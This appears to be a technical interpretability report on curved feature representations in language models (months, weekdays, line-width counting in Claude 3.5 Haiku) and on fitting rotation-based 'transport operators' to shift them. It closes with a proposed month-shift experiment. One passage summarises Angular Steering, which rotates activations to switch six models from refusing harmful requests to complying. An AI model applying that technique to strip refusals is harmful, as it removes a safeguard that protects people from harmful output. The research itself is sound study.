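(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off with time. "Next month" turns the first plane by 30 degrees, the second by 60 and so on. Because aₙ shrinks as n grows, the first two components show a circle, and a third bends it into a saddle. The part that alternates in sign from month to month, which no real generator can handle on its own, is the weakest of all.

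This curve matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and activations in Gemma 2 2B well. The theory covers only the word vectors, so the match in Gemma is an empirical observation. The months still formed a circle when the counts for every pair of months were replaced with the values expected by chance, because the counts for other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are enough to put the months in order.

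*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. If word statistics stay the same under a group of transformations, the vectors are built from the smallest blocks into which that group's matrices can be split. For a cycle, these are the plane rotations that Cohen and Welling used. The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere, where the rotations no longer commute.

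This explanation makes operators more plausible as descriptions but less plausible as mechanisms. Models that only record word counts represent the months as a circle, even though they never calculate a date. A rotation that fits a language model's months may therefore reflect a regularity in its training text. To establish that the rotation is a mechanism, one still has to show that some layer carries it out.

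### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real text breaks the symmetry in several ways, some more harmful to an operator than others. One is that "May" is also a verb, which pushes it off the circle in word vectors, so Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they choose the plane. A rotation by 30 degrees then misses by the same distance from April to May and from May to June, but the other ten steps are unaffected. In Gemma, the problem fades over the layers if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. An operator fitted in a later layer, with clear prompts, should therefore work better than one fitted to the word vectors.

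Many seasonal words support the main circle, so a disturbance that affects only a few word pairs barely changes it. The smaller components have less support, so an operator should be most reliable in the first one or two planes.

A sequence of years has two ends, so projecting it onto a few components has a different effect than projecting a cycle. In a cycle, the sine and cosine at each frequency form a plane, so dropping the higher frequencies leaves an exact rotation. In an open sequence, each component has a different frequency, so no two form such a pair. If co-occurrence falls off slowly, the first two components are close to sin(πx/2) and ½ cos(πx), up to a common scale, where x runs from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last. Together they trace an arch on which the steps between years shrink toward zero at both ends. An orbit of a linear generator can't come to a stop this way,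 so no such orbit follows the arch exactly. In the full space, the distance between two years still depends only on their separation, and a rotation can exist there. Reducing the years to two components before looking for the operator may therefore remove it.

The spacing of the years can be uneven too. In the word vectors, the world wars put kinks in the curve because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a larger effect in GPT-2 small. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that each value has its own direction and that the cosine similarity of nearby directions falls with the squared distance between their values. Since two unit vectors u and v satisfy ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), small steps in value cover proportional lengths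 on the curve, and so do longer paths, which are sums of small steps.

The twentieth-century years lay along a curve in almost perfect order but were not evenly spaced. Modell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 when they instead measured distance by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after equal spacing had failed, so it needs testing on other models. If it holds, no generator with a constant coefficient can represent "one year later" in GPT-2. The same problem arises for numbers placed at log n.

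For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, equal spacing around a loop fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97. But a generator requires more than equal spacing, because a curve with evenly spaced points can still bend more sharply in some places than in others. Modell and colleagues note that the two-dimensional plots of weekdays and months in Mistral hide bends that appear in a third dimension, and that a simple distance usually fitted only when they kept just a few components. The components they dropped often had clear structure, so an operator fitted to the remaining few may describe only part of how the model represents a date.

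## How transformer layers shift and compare positions on a curve

A transformer layer applies the same weights to every activation that reaches it. If a language model moves points along its curves by a fixed rule, the rule should be somewhere in those weights. Attention heads are a good place to look, because they compare activations at different tokens. A head computes a score

score = xᵀMy, with M = W_QᵀW_K

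where x is the activation at the current token, y is the activation at an earlier one, and the query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K stay fixed after training. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. If x and y lie on curves, M can slide one curve along the other before comparing them.

### Finding the end of a line

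Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Much of a language model's training text, such as code, emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line breaks, the model must count the characters so far, work out how wide the lines are, and check whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, without their lengths. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line, whatever the width.

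The character count lies on the six-dimensional curve described at the start of this report. Of the ten features that cover the curve, those for higher counts are active over wider ranges. At the tokens that end a line, the model also represents the width of that line on a separate curve.

To compare the two curves, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each count and each width. In the residual stream, each count's probe was most similar to the probe for the equal width, but the cosine similarity never rose much above 0.25. After they multiplied the count probes by one head's W_Q and the width probes by its W_K, the best matches had a similarity close to 1, and each count matched a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, and the same matrix works for every width. A random head in the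 same layer showed almost no pattern.

This matrix brings two curves that point in mostly different directions into a common space and simultaneously shifts one along the other.

### Why the match peaks at a chosen offset

Suppose that, in the head's space, both curves follow the same orbit p(n) = exp(nA)p₀, where A is antisymmetric and so turns several planes. If the head shifts the count i forward by δ, its score for the width k depends only on how far apart the two points then are, as shown earlier:

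p(i + δ)·p(k) = Σⱼ rⱼ² cos(ωⱼ(k − i − δ))

where rⱼ is the curve's radius in plane j and ωⱼ is the angle it turns per character. All the cosines equal 1 when k − i = δ, so the score peaks when exactly δ characters remain, whatever the count and width are.

Six dimensions have room for three planes. The following scores are for planes with periods of 160, 80 and 53⅓ characters, each with radius 1. These values are idealised and do not come from Haiku:

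| Characters remaining | Score with δ = 0 | Score with δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 2.01 |
| 30 | −1.25 | 0.00 |
| 50 | −0.17 | −1.00 |

Away from the peak, the three cosines partly cancel, but their sum doesn't fade smoothly. With no offset, the score climbs back to just above zero near 57 characters. Gurnee and colleagues call this rise and fall "ringing" and observe it in Haiku, where the softmax keeps the weaker matches from having much effect. If the model stored counts along a straight line instead, the score would be a product of two numbers, so it would grow steadily with either of them and have no peak to mark the end of a line.

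One head is not enough to determine the number of characters remaining, because its score is the same at equal distances on either side of its peak. In the table, the head with δ = 10 gives the same score for 0 and 20 characters remaining, while the head with δ = 0 gives them very different scores. One of Haiku's heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, and other heads in the same layer, with different offsets, resolve the ambiguity.

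Each of these heads has an almost one-dimensional output, but the outputs of three heads add up to a curve that represents the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions. A single plane shows how this can happen. If d characters remain, a head with no offset computes cos ωd, and a head whose offset is a quarter of the period computes sin ωd. Together, these values give a point on a new circle, and the point's position represents d, the difference between the two original quantities. This picture is only approximate because the softmax distorts the real outputs.

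Near the end of the network, the model places the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't, without movement along either curve. On real text, the boundary reached an AUC of 0.91 for predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether Haiku has a shift operator

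These heads are the most direct evidence in this report that a language model's weights slide a curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues estimated each head's offset by finding the best match for each count and averaging the results. Neither the paper nor its appendices fit a matrix that takes every count to the next, test one on held-out counts, or estimate a generator. One appendix compares three heads, of which one keeps the curves aligned and the other two shift them in opposite directions. The three could be exp(δA) with a shared generator A and different values of δ, but the paper does not test this.

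Another appendix constructs a shift map for an idealised circle of vectors whose similarities depend only on how far apart they are on the circle. This is a special case of the earlier argument that such similarities imply a rotation. The map still works after the vectors are projected onto their few strongest pairs of sines and cosines.

Gurnee and colleagues also note that most strongly curved embeddings of a circle or a line have no such linear map, including the curves from their own simulation of points that attract their neighbours and repel the rest. Fitting a curve into a few dimensions therefore does not guarantee that a matrix can slide it along itself. Haiku's curve is close to the idealised one, since sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. Some of the mismatch arises because the features widen, whereas a rotation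 at constant speed would make them all equally wide.

Even if the shift is an exact rotation, the head uses it only to compute the attention score. It does not write the shifted count back to the residual stream, so the count there does not change.

In the mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the model computes the character count afresh at each token, rather than using an operator to rotate the previous token's point on the curve by the length of the new token. For the first few tokens of a line, a head in the first layer attends to the last line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern gives a rough number of tokens, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and corrects if the words are long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but different heads make this switch in attention at different distances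 from the line break, so the sum of their outputs curves. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Interventions confirm that these parts matter. Deleting the count's subspace raised the model's error substantially only where the next token was a line break. Inserting the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones also tended to draw the heads' attention away.

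In a further test, the last line of the prompt had 42 characters. At its last two tokens and in three early layers, the researchers changed each activation a to

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for the count c. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The position on the curve therefore affects the output, but this edit is not a transport operator. It looks up the start and the destination in a table of averages and adds the difference, so it would work just as well on a curve that no generator can follow. To test an operator, one would compute the destination with exp(tA), using the same A from every starting count.

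Such a test also needs the right variable. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress studying line breaking with probes alone, because they were probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They later used sparse features to find which quantities to look for. An operator fitted to labelled pairs would have the same problem if the labels did not match what the model represents.

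### Rotations that designers build in

Many transformers do contain exact plane rotations, because their designers put them there. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) supplies the order by rotating each query q and key k by an amount proportional to its token's position:

(R(m)q)·(R(n)k) = qᵀR(n − m)k, with R(m) = exp(mA)

*Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) describes how the method divides the space of vectors with d entries into d/2 planes. Each plane rotates at its own speed, so A consists of copies of J multiplied by different constants. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotations don't change the vector's length. Position affects the score only through the difference between m and n.

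The rotations in rotary position embedding (RoPE) form a one-parameter Lie group in the strict sense, and are a simple case of Cohen and Welling's form W R(s) Wᵀ. The model's designers choose the generator, and the coefficient is just the token's position in the text. The rotation acts only on queries and keys, so it does not move the representation of a weekday or a number in the residual stream.

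A head can use RoPE to favour a fixed distance, for the same reason that a boundary head favours a fixed number of remaining characters. If its weights turn the query back by δ steps relative to the key, the score peaks δ tokens earlier. This distance is measured in tokens, but two lines of 50 characters can contain different numbers of tokens, so Haiku also needs a representation of characters.

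### Why a variable amount needs a product

A fixed matrix gives a fixed shift, so a boundary head with an offset of 10 uses that offset for every text. As with the number helix, adding two numbers that both vary requires one of them to set how far the other moves.

A linear layer cannot do this, even if it receives both numbers' points on the circle. Each of its outputs has the form f(a) + g(b), with one part that depends on a and another that depends on b. Take a circle with period 10 and let a and b each be 0 or 5. The cosine coordinate of a + b should be:

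| | b = 0 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a = 5 | −1 | 1 |

If the entries of this table had the form f(a) + g(b), its two diagonals would have equal sums. They sum to 2 and −2, so no choice of f and g works. The trigonometric identity behind the Clock procedure reproduces the table because it multiplies the two numbers' coordinates.

A transformer can form such products in at least two ways. The attention score multiplies a query by a key, and the boundary heads use this to compare two varying quantities with one fixed matrix. An MLP can use the identity xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²], since its non-linear neurons can approximate the squares.

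Researchers first studied how networks shift positions on a curve in small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the Clock procedure in these networks, and Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed it for language models. The small networks don't store a separate matrix exp(bA) for each number b being added.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found networks that use a different method, which they called the Pizza. If we simply add the points at angles α and β, we get

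2 cos(½(α − β)) · (cos ½(α + β), sin ½(α + β))

The sum of the two points lies along a line at angle (α + β)/2, so later layers can compute α + β from it without rotating either point. But the length of the sum depends on α − β, and it is zero when the points are opposite each other, as 0 and 5 are on the circle with period 10. The network needs circles with other periods to cover these cases.

### Letting the input set the amount

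*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) builds the variable rotation into the transformer architecture, letting each token determine how far to rotate. A learned projection reduces the token's vector to one or two numbers, then expands these into a rotation amount Δ for each plane. Because the amounts add up when successive rotations share a generator, the network can sum them for the whole text in parallel and compute each rotation once. If every token has the same fixed Δ, the version that rotates queries and keys is exactly RoPE.

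To test it, Rambaud and colleagues used sequences that alternate between steps on a grid and the objects found there. When a path returns to a place, the model has to predict the object it saw before. Nobody tells the model which tokens are steps. The harder test used longer paths, a larger grid and more empty squares than the training data:

| Model | Layers | One dimension, harder test | Two dimensions, as in training | Two dimensions, harder test |
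|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| MapFormer, one number per token | 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MapFormer, two numbers per token | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The values are accuracies. With one number per token, the model solves the one-dimensional task but not the two-dimensional one, as we would expect if the numbers represent movements. The learned rotations confirm this, since objects cause almost no rotation and opposite steps cause opposite rotations. On nested brackets, the model learned opposite movements for opening and closing a bracket, and it handled sequences up to four times as long as those in training.

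This transformer uses transport operators in nearly the full sense, because it learns how fast each plane rotates and infers the transformation coefficients from the input. Such a model could count characters by rotating the planes at each token in proportion to the token's length, whereas Haiku rebuilds the count with attention.

The results on ordinary language are less striking. A 12-layer MapFormer trained on web text had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 18.79, compared with 19.14 for RoPE, and showed no clear improvement on a grammar test. The parallel sum also requires movements that commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Order does matter in family trees, where "my mother's brother" is not "my brother's mother". Rambaud and colleagues could train a version for family trees, but it had to process the steps one after another.

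### Transformers trained on transformed shapes

A transformer may also learn to account for a movement without any special architecture. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, given as sets of points, and showed them transformed copies of every shape. The models had two blocks with one attention head each and no position encoding. They learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale most easily, combinations of these less easily, and transformations that change angles least easily. For the first three types, what they learned also worked on larger transformations than those in training.

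The model handles rotations, shifts and changes of scale through different mechanisms. Rotating the whole shape hardly changes the attention scores xᵢᵀBxⱼ, and doesn't change them at all if B is a multiple of the identity, because rotations preserve inner products. For shifts, all the points often attend to the same landmark point, and the head's output tends to oppose the residual stream, as it would if the model were subtracting the landmark to obtain relative positions. For scale, normalisation removes most of the change, and attention outputs that are large compared with the residual stream reduce the influence of what is left.

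In all three cases, the model learns to cancel the movement, whereas a transport operator should preserve it, so that turning the input turns the internal vectors correspondingly. Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked for this in models trained to predict which direction a surface faces at each point, since that direction turns with the shape. They did not know how rotating the input acts on the larger internal space, so they measured the inner products between the head's internal vectors for the points of a shape. The inner products changed little when the shape turned.

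For each shape, some rotation of the internal space therefore approximately matches the turn. But the rotation could differ between a chair and a table, and an operator has to work for both. The researchers leave it to future work to determine the form of these internal movements and to test the mechanisms with interventions.

### Maps from one layer to the next

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, use almost the same name for a different object. Their operator predicts the activation v at a later layer from the activation at an earlier one, for the same token:

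v(l + k) ≈ T v(l) + b

In this report, a transport operator maps the representation of Monday to that of Tuesday, whereas T maps the representation of Monday at layer 6 to its representation at layer 10. T has no adjustable coefficient or exponential, and each pair of layers needs its own matrix.

Szablewski and Masiak used regression to fit linear maps between layers of Gemma 2 2B, to find out which features pass through several layers unchanged apart from a linear map and which ones later layers compute anew. They then checked how well the maps predicted each SAE feature. At layer 10, the maps predicted many features with an R² above 0.95 from one or four layers earlier. Accuracy was generally lower over longer distances and in later layers. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and the effective number that a linear map could carry fell from 2,198 across one layer to 1,291 across ten.

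They also replaced real activations with predicted ones at 5 of 256 positions. This caused less than 1.2% as much damage as zeroing those activations for distances below five layers, and 7.1% as much for ten layers. Some of this success is expected because each layer adds to the residual stream, leaving much of the earlier activation in place. The study covers one model and ignores information that attention brings from other tokens.

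If exp(A) advances the weekday at one layer and T can be inverted on the part of the space that contains the weekdays, then T exp(A) T⁻¹ should advance the weekday at the later layer, apart from the constant b. If an operator fitted separately at that layer differs, either the representation has changed non-linearly or at least one of the fits is wrong.

### Linear maps for relations

A relation such as "the capital of" also takes one thing to another. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single map can describe it:

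o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation for a subject such as "Italy" at a middle layer, and o is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "Rome". W is the average of the derivatives of o with respect to s for eight examples, not a regression fit. The factor β makes up for the average map's tendency to underestimate how much o changes.

For 48% of 47 relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It also did better than adding a fixed vector to s. This resembles the weekday example, where a rotation worked and a fixed vector did not. But s and o come from different layers, so a matrix may be needed here just to convert between the two layers' representations. For the same reason, one can't apply the map twice, whereas "next day" applied twice should give the day after next.

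The quality of the fit varies greatly between relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* and found that the fit agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They could predict much of this variation without using the relation. They used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to estimate what the model was ready to output about each subject, and checked how highly this ranked the answer to the relation. Across 28 relations, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the agreement.

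Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a linear map works mainly when the subject's activation already contains the answer. Some relations also fit well because many of their answers start with the same token. For people's universities, the model's first token is "University" for 54 of 91 subjects, so the map can succeed without distinguishing one university from another.

The same caution applies to dates. If the activation for Monday already contains information about Tuesday, a matrix can read out "Tuesday" without moving anything along the circle. A rotation that also gives the right answer after two, three and four applications would be harder to explain as a readout of stored information.

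Hernandez and colleagues also ran their maps in reverse. To make the model give the answer o′ instead of o, they changed the subject's activation by

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

where W⁺ approximately inverts the strongest directions of W and ignores the weak ones. For relations with a good map, such edits could change the model's answer. The edit adds a vector that depends on the old answer and the new one, just as the swap of average activations in Haiku depends on both counts.

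## Shifting a feature by intervention in a language model

A researcher can also shift a feature by changing the activation h at one token while the model runs. If the token is "January" and the model then answers as if it were "February", the change has moved the month forward by one.

There are several ways to make such a change. In the table, μᵢ is the average activation for value i, s is a curve through these averages with u as the position along it, and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace.

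| Method | New activation | What the researcher needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | h + v | Examples of two values |
| Stored averages | h − μᵢ + μⱼ | The starting value, and an average for every value |
| Rotation in a plane | h + V(exp(θJ) − I)Vᵀh | The plane and the angle |
| Fitted curve | s(u + t) | An average for every value, their order, and whether the curve closes |
| Shortest path | A point on the shortest route from μᵢ to μⱼ | Both ends and a measure of distance |
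| Transport operator | h + V(exp(tA) − I)Vᵀ(h − m) | Labelled pairs, the subspace and its centre m |

The rotation is the simplest transport operator, with a single plane and its centre at the origin.

### Adding vectors and swapping averages

The fixed vector v is usually the difference between two averages. It can work even for a curved feature if the task uses only one direction of the curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen represents numbers on a curve but compares two numbers along one direction. A single attention head and a residual connection add the two numbers' positions along that direction.

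In other cases, steering in a straight line also changes something that should stay fixed. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model whose predictions followed a bell curve, trying to raise the mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Steering in a straight line, using a difference of average activations, made the predictions too widely spread by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve of activations for means between 300 and 500 kept the spread close to its original value.

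Adding a fixed vector fails from most starting points on a ring, as the weekday example showed. Averaging the steps from each month to the next doesn't help, because the twelve steps lead back to January and so add up to zero.

Stored averages avoid this because each pair of months gets its own vector. But a successful intervention does not show that any rule connects the positions, as with Haiku's character count and the circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

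### Rotating in a plane

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations in a fixed plane, mainly to control whether a model refuses harmful requests. Two directions define the plane. The first is the difference between the average activations for 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions. This difference varies slightly between layers, and the second direction is the one along which it varies most. The method rotates the copy of the activation that each attention and MLP block receives as input.

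The formula in the table turns every activation by the same angle. In their experiments, however, Vu and Nguyen turned activations to a chosen angle θ:

h − p + ‖p‖ V(cos θ, sin θ)ᵀ

where p is the part of h in the plane. Applied to weekdays, this would turn every day into Friday, and a second application would change nothing. The experiments therefore test what different positions in a plane do, and leave open whether one rotation can mean "next" from every starting point.

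Vu and Nguyen tried target angles around the full circle in steps of 10 degrees, on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models went from refusing to complying and back, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusals in five of the six. Scores on general benchmarks mostly did not drop, but Qwen2.5-3B did worse at target angles between 160 and 280 degrees. These tests used a version that rotates only activations pointing towards the refusal direction. When Vu and Nguyen rotated all activations, the two smallest models often produced incoherent text.

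Vu and Nguyen argue that rotation suits these models because the models rescale each activation before a block processes it, which leaves mainly its direction. They point out that adding a vector and then restoring the original length is also a rotation, but the plane of that rotation contains the activation h and so differs from one activation to the next. On the weekday ring, rescaling after the addition would return Thursday to the correct radius but leave it at 136 degrees, while Friday is at 206 degrees.

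### Following a curve between two values

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along fitted curves. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, they fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) through the averages. Then they replaced the activation with each of 50 points from one average to another, either along the curve or along the straight line between them.

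Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely near the middle of the line than any single answer of the right kind.

To measure this, they fitted another curve to the model's ordinary output distributions. For each output p along the path, they found the distance to the nearest distribution q on that curve, then added up these distances. The distance is −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if p and q are identical. They tested weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. On average, the total was 2.8 times lower for the curved path than for the straight one.

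Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the comparison and added a new path. They measured a small step δ in activation space by how much it changes the output, roughly ‖Dδ‖, where D is the derivative of the square roots of the output probabilities. The shortest path under this measure should avoid needless changes in behaviour. Computing D requires differentiating through the rest of the model at every point, so they trained a small network whose codes are as far apart as the corresponding outputs. On the weekday task, the path found with this network was nearly identical to the one from the exact calculation. The method needs the list of possible answers but no label for each prompt.

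The table gives the distances from ordinary outputs in both studies. Lower is better, and the values are comparable only within a study.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Original study, curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Repeat, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Repeat, curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
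| Repeat, shortest path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

In the repeat, the curve had almost no advantage over the line, but neither steered the model well. In the weekday test, a day of the week was the most likely next word at only 4% of the points on the line and 5% of those on the curve. Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, and they attribute the weak steering to the 64-dimensional subspace, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted their curves in 64 dimensions and did change the model's answer. The disagreement between the two studies is unresolved.

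The shortest path also had an advantage unrelated to its shape, because it replaced all 4,096 dimensions. At its end, the target weekday had a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the other two paths. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, and every version of their method that they tried in 64 dimensions failed to steer. Testing a line and a curve that also replace the full activation would show how much the path itself contributes.

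The original study's comparison also favors the spline, which passes through the average for every day in between, while the straight line uses only the two endpoints. A fairer comparison would connect the same averages with straight segments. If that path did as well as the spline, the smooth bends between the averages would add nothing.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday ring at a constant speed in layers 2 and 28 of the same model. At layer 28 the output changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2 it hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days, and this contrast grew as the signal passed through later layers. They expected late layers to represent the coming output, so the smooth path at layer 28 may be a gradual shift of probability between answers rather than a representation of times between Monday and Tuesday.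 The questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used also push the model towards naming a day, with the seven day names getting 74% of the next-word probability, compared with 2% in the ordinary sentences that Gupta and colleagues used.

A path between two known ends is of limited use for moving a feature "one step further". For ages, the shortest path reached its target but passed through only 14% of the ages in between, while the curve passed through 95%. The curve gives a usable rule for taking a step, which is to find the current position u and move to u + t.

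Two other methods also move the activation along a curved path. *Curveball Steering* (2026) maps the activation into coordinates built from products of its entries, adds a fixed vector there and maps the result back. The path can follow an arc, but if the map back were exact, twelve equal steps in one direction could never return to January. *PersonaManifold* (2026) moves between personas by linking each stored activation to its nearest neighbours and smoothing the shortest path through these links.

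### The missing study

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study that learned a dictionary of generators on a language model's activations. The searches did not cover blogs, forums or other websites, so such work may exist elsewhere.

Several studies come close to using transport operators to shift a feature in a language model. Szablewski and Masiak fitted matrices to a language model, but their matrices connect layers and leave the feature's value unchanged. Fallah and colleagues learned a full dictionary of operators in the feature space of image networks. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) lists LieGG among methods that learn generators or extract them from trained networks. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* used synthetic data and simulated physics.

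*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to look for a matrix that shifts a feature. It studies a simplified model in which the final context vectors and output weights can be chosen freely. If moving every context and next word one place along a cycle leaves the training data unchanged, the best solution has the same symmetry, so moving the context one place moves all the output scores one place. In that ideal case, an exact matrix exists for whole steps. Real text has the symmetry only roughly, and the theorem covers the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

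### Size and placement

A generator for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions is a large object, but most of it is unnecessary if the feature lies in a few dimensions:

| What the generator acts on | Entries |
|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions | 16,777,216 |
| 64 separate blocks of 64 dimensions | 262,144 |
| A 64-dimensional subspace | 4,096 |
| A six-dimensional subspace | 36 |
| A plane | 4 |

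Fewer than 500 full generators would have as many entries as a model with 8 billion parameters. The small numbers at the bottom are slightly misleading because they leave out the subspace, which must also be specified. Six directions in 4,096 dimensions take 24,576 numbers. Those directions can come from averages that ignore the order of the values, so they do not make it easier for the generator to fit a false order.

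Even a small subspace can have too many dimensions for the data. Seven weekday averages, measured from their common centre, usually span exactly six dimensions, so a perfect fit by a 6 × 6 matrix would be uninformative for the reason given earlier. With 150 character counts in six dimensions, each of the 149 one-character steps gives six equations, so a good fit would be informative because the matrix's 36 unknowns would have to satisfy 894 equations closely.

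The researcher also has to decide where the operator acts. Fitting a full generator on the raw activation requires far more data than the seven days of the week or the twelve months of the year can supply. Restricting the operator to a subspace solves this, but the operator then moves everything in the subspace, including information unrelated to months.

A sparse autoencoder offers a way around this. Let z be the part of the decoded vector that comes from the month features, and change the activation to

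h + (exp(tA) − I)z

On text without months, these features should be inactive, so z is zero and the operator does nothing. However, the operator also leaves unchanged any part of the month's representation that the SAE missed. If the features capture 80% of January's position on the ring, the result is a mixture of 80% February and 20% January.

### Tests that an operator could fail

For any matrix A, even a random one, exp(−A) undoes exp(A), and applying exp(A) twice equals applying exp(2A). Checking these properties therefore can't show whether an operator shifts a feature correctly in a language model. Dinh and Deny could rely on them because they trained their image network to fit its operator. A language model that wasn't trained this way must be tested by comparing the operator's results with activations that the operator did not produce.

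To test the inverse, one would fit A only on forward steps, apply exp(−A) to the activation for "February", and compare the result with the real activation for "January" in the same sentence. To test composition, one would fit a separate generator to pairs two months apart and check whether it moves months to the same places as exp(2A). The coefficient must be fixed at 1 for every one-month pair, because a fitted coefficient could hide uneven spacing.

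The most important alternative to exp(A) is an unrestricted matrix B, fitted to the same pairs in the same subspace. If B works and exp(A) doesn't, the model may have a linear rule for whole steps that no continuous movement produces. If both work equally well, results on whole steps give no reason to prefer the generator A, and only tests at positions between steps can distinguish them.

To measure the error, one can adapt a formula from Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*. Let F(x) be the activation for text x, and let x⁺ be the same text with the next month in place of the original one. The error is the average of

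‖F(x⁺) − exp(A)F(x)‖²

with both activations measured from the centre of the subspace. Dividing by the error of leaving the activation alone shows whether the operator helps at all. Li and Cheng measure task accuracy separately from such errors, for good reason. In their image experiments, accuracy on rotated photographs rose by 1.34 percentage points while the normalised error fell only from 0.983 to 0.831, where zero would be an exact match.

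### Design for a month-shift experiment

The following experiment is a proposed design and has no results yet. It uses months because Llama 3 8B answers nearly all questions about months correctly, so its answers are a reliable measure.

**Data.** The dataset has 60 openings that a month can complete, such as "The lease began in", each completed with all twelve months. The twelve prompts for each opening differ only in the month. They can end at the month, because text after a token doesn't affect that token's activation. Forty openings are for fitting and 20 are for testing.

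To choose the layer, the experimenter gives the model prompts such as "Two months from January is" and, one layer at a time, replaces the stored average for January with the one for February at the month's token. The chosen layer is the one where this swap most often changes the answer from March to April, using only the fitting data. The swap's success rate is the standard for the operator to match. If even the correct average doesn't change the answer at a layer, the operator's failure there would mean little.

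Each fit leaves out one month and uses the four directions in which the averages of the other eleven months vary most, which leaves room for two planes. The ten remaining one-month steps give 40 equations for the 16 entries of A. The procedure then applies exp(A) to the missing month. Twelve fits leave out each month once.

The centre moved with the context in the weekday experiments, so the test needs two versions. One uses a single average centre, and the other estimates a separate centre for each opening by running it with the other months. The second version is a best case with little practical use, since anyone who can run the opening with every month already has the activation they want. The difference between the two results shows how much the centre's movement worsens the intervention.

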